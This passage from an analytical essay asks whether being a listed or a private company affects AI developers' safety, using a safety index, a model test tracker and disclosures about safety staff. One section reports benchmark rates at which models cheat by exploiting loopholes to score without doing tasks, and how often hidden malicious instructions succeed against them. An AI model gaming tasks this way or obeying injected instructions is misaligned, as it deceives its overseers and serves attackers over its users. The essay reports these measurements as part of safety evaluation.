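The four listed developers have an average score of 1.27 and the five private ones 1.28, but the private group includes both the best and the worst scores in the index. Z.ai is counted as listed, although it had been listed for less than five months. If it is counted as private, the averages become 1.40 for listed developers and 1.21 for private ones.

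The result changes again when developers are grouped by today's ownership. Moving Anthropic and xAI to the listed group, now that both have sold shares, makes listed developers look safer, with an average of 1.40 against 1.03 for private ones, although no company's score has changed.

Scores vary so much within each group that only a very large difference between the groups would be statistically significant. The averages on 3 June would have had to differ by about 1.4 points, more than a full letter grade, to meet the usual standard. Being listed could therefore have a sizeable effect on safety that does not show up in these data.

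The index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The institute says it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about them, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Only five companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise a company's grade.

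The institute also has its own view that competition may reward profits over safety, and it says it wants the index to counter this through reputational pressure. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company could reasonably reject that proposal and still test its models well.

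Changes between editions may be more useful than the grades, and they show that a listed company can improve. In the previous edition, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By summer 2026 Meta, which is listed, had risen to fourth, partly because it had published a more detailed safety framework and tested its models more.

xAI fell to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the survey. SpaceX bought xAI and prepared its own IPO between the two editions. The purchase or the preparations may have led xAI to put less into safety or disclose less about it. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children.

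### Tests of the models themselves

Testing models directly avoids some of the problems of grading documents. The safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December that brings together 17 such tests. One measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

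These cheating rates seem to favour private ownership, since OpenAI is private and Anthropic had been listed for only a few weeks. But Google's Gemini 4 models were best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which succeeded against them in only 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. The worst result, 94.3%, came from a model that anyone can download and run, made by the chip company Nvidia, which is also listed. Skill and priorities in training probably explain more of these differences than ownership does.

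The Grok score is one of the few measurements of SpaceX's AI work since its listing. Without an earlier Grok model's score on the same test, it does not show whether the company has become more or less careful.

### Safety staff and budgets

Spending on safety would be a more direct test of short-termism than grades or test scores, but outsiders know very little about it. The institute asked companies in its survey how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five that answered, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams without giving their size.

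No major developer seems to publish a safety budget. In its survey answers, OpenAI mentions an initial commitment of $25 billion by its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which promised in March to invest at least $1 billion of that sum within a year. But the money covers health research and the treatment of disease as well as AI safety, and it includes support for outside organisations, so it does not show how much the company spends on making its own models safe.

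Even a published safety headcount would need careful reading, because developers may define safety staff differently. One might count everyone who works on blocking harmful requests, while another counts only researchers working on future risks. Moving 50 engineers to a team that counts as safety could double a company's reported safety staff without changing anyone's work.

### Why so few developers cannot show the effect of a listing

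Alphabet and Meta, which are listed, can pay for AI from their advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which are private, depend far more on investors and AI customers. If Meta delays a model, most of its revenue continues. A comparison of Meta with OpenAI therefore partly measures the effect of having another business, as well as any effect of being listed.

Founders can outvote other shareholders at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, yet Anthropic came first in the index and xAI seventh. The difference seems to reflect what the founders want and how they built their companies.

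Governments can also force a delay, whether a developer is listed or private. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Chinese developers work under different laws, and the index's reviewers thought the grades of several largely reflected those laws rather than the companies' own efforts. Three of the nine developers in the index are Chinese, and two of them are in the small listed group.

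Developers also respond to one another. If one company shortens its tests because it is listed, a private competitor may do the same to keep up. Comparing the two would then show no difference, even though the listing had made both less careful. Both could instead become more careful if one company's pause made it easier for others to slow down.

Following a single company through its IPO avoids some of these problems, but the company may change its behaviour before it lists. Suppose a developer tests each model for eight weeks. A year before its IPO it cuts this to six weeks to show investors faster growth, and after the IPO it cuts it to five. Comparing the months just before and after the IPO would show the one-week cut but miss the earlier two-week cut. A company might instead test more carefully before the IPO, because an accident could ruin the sale, and then return to its usual tests.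 The same comparison would then exaggerate the lasting effect of being listed.

Safety problems can also affect whether a company lists. If Altman meant what he told Fortune about safety and the delayed IPO, as Estrada reported it, the problems that led OpenAI to pause training also helped keep it private. OpenAI would then look like a private company that took costly precautions, when the need for those precautions was part of why it was still private.
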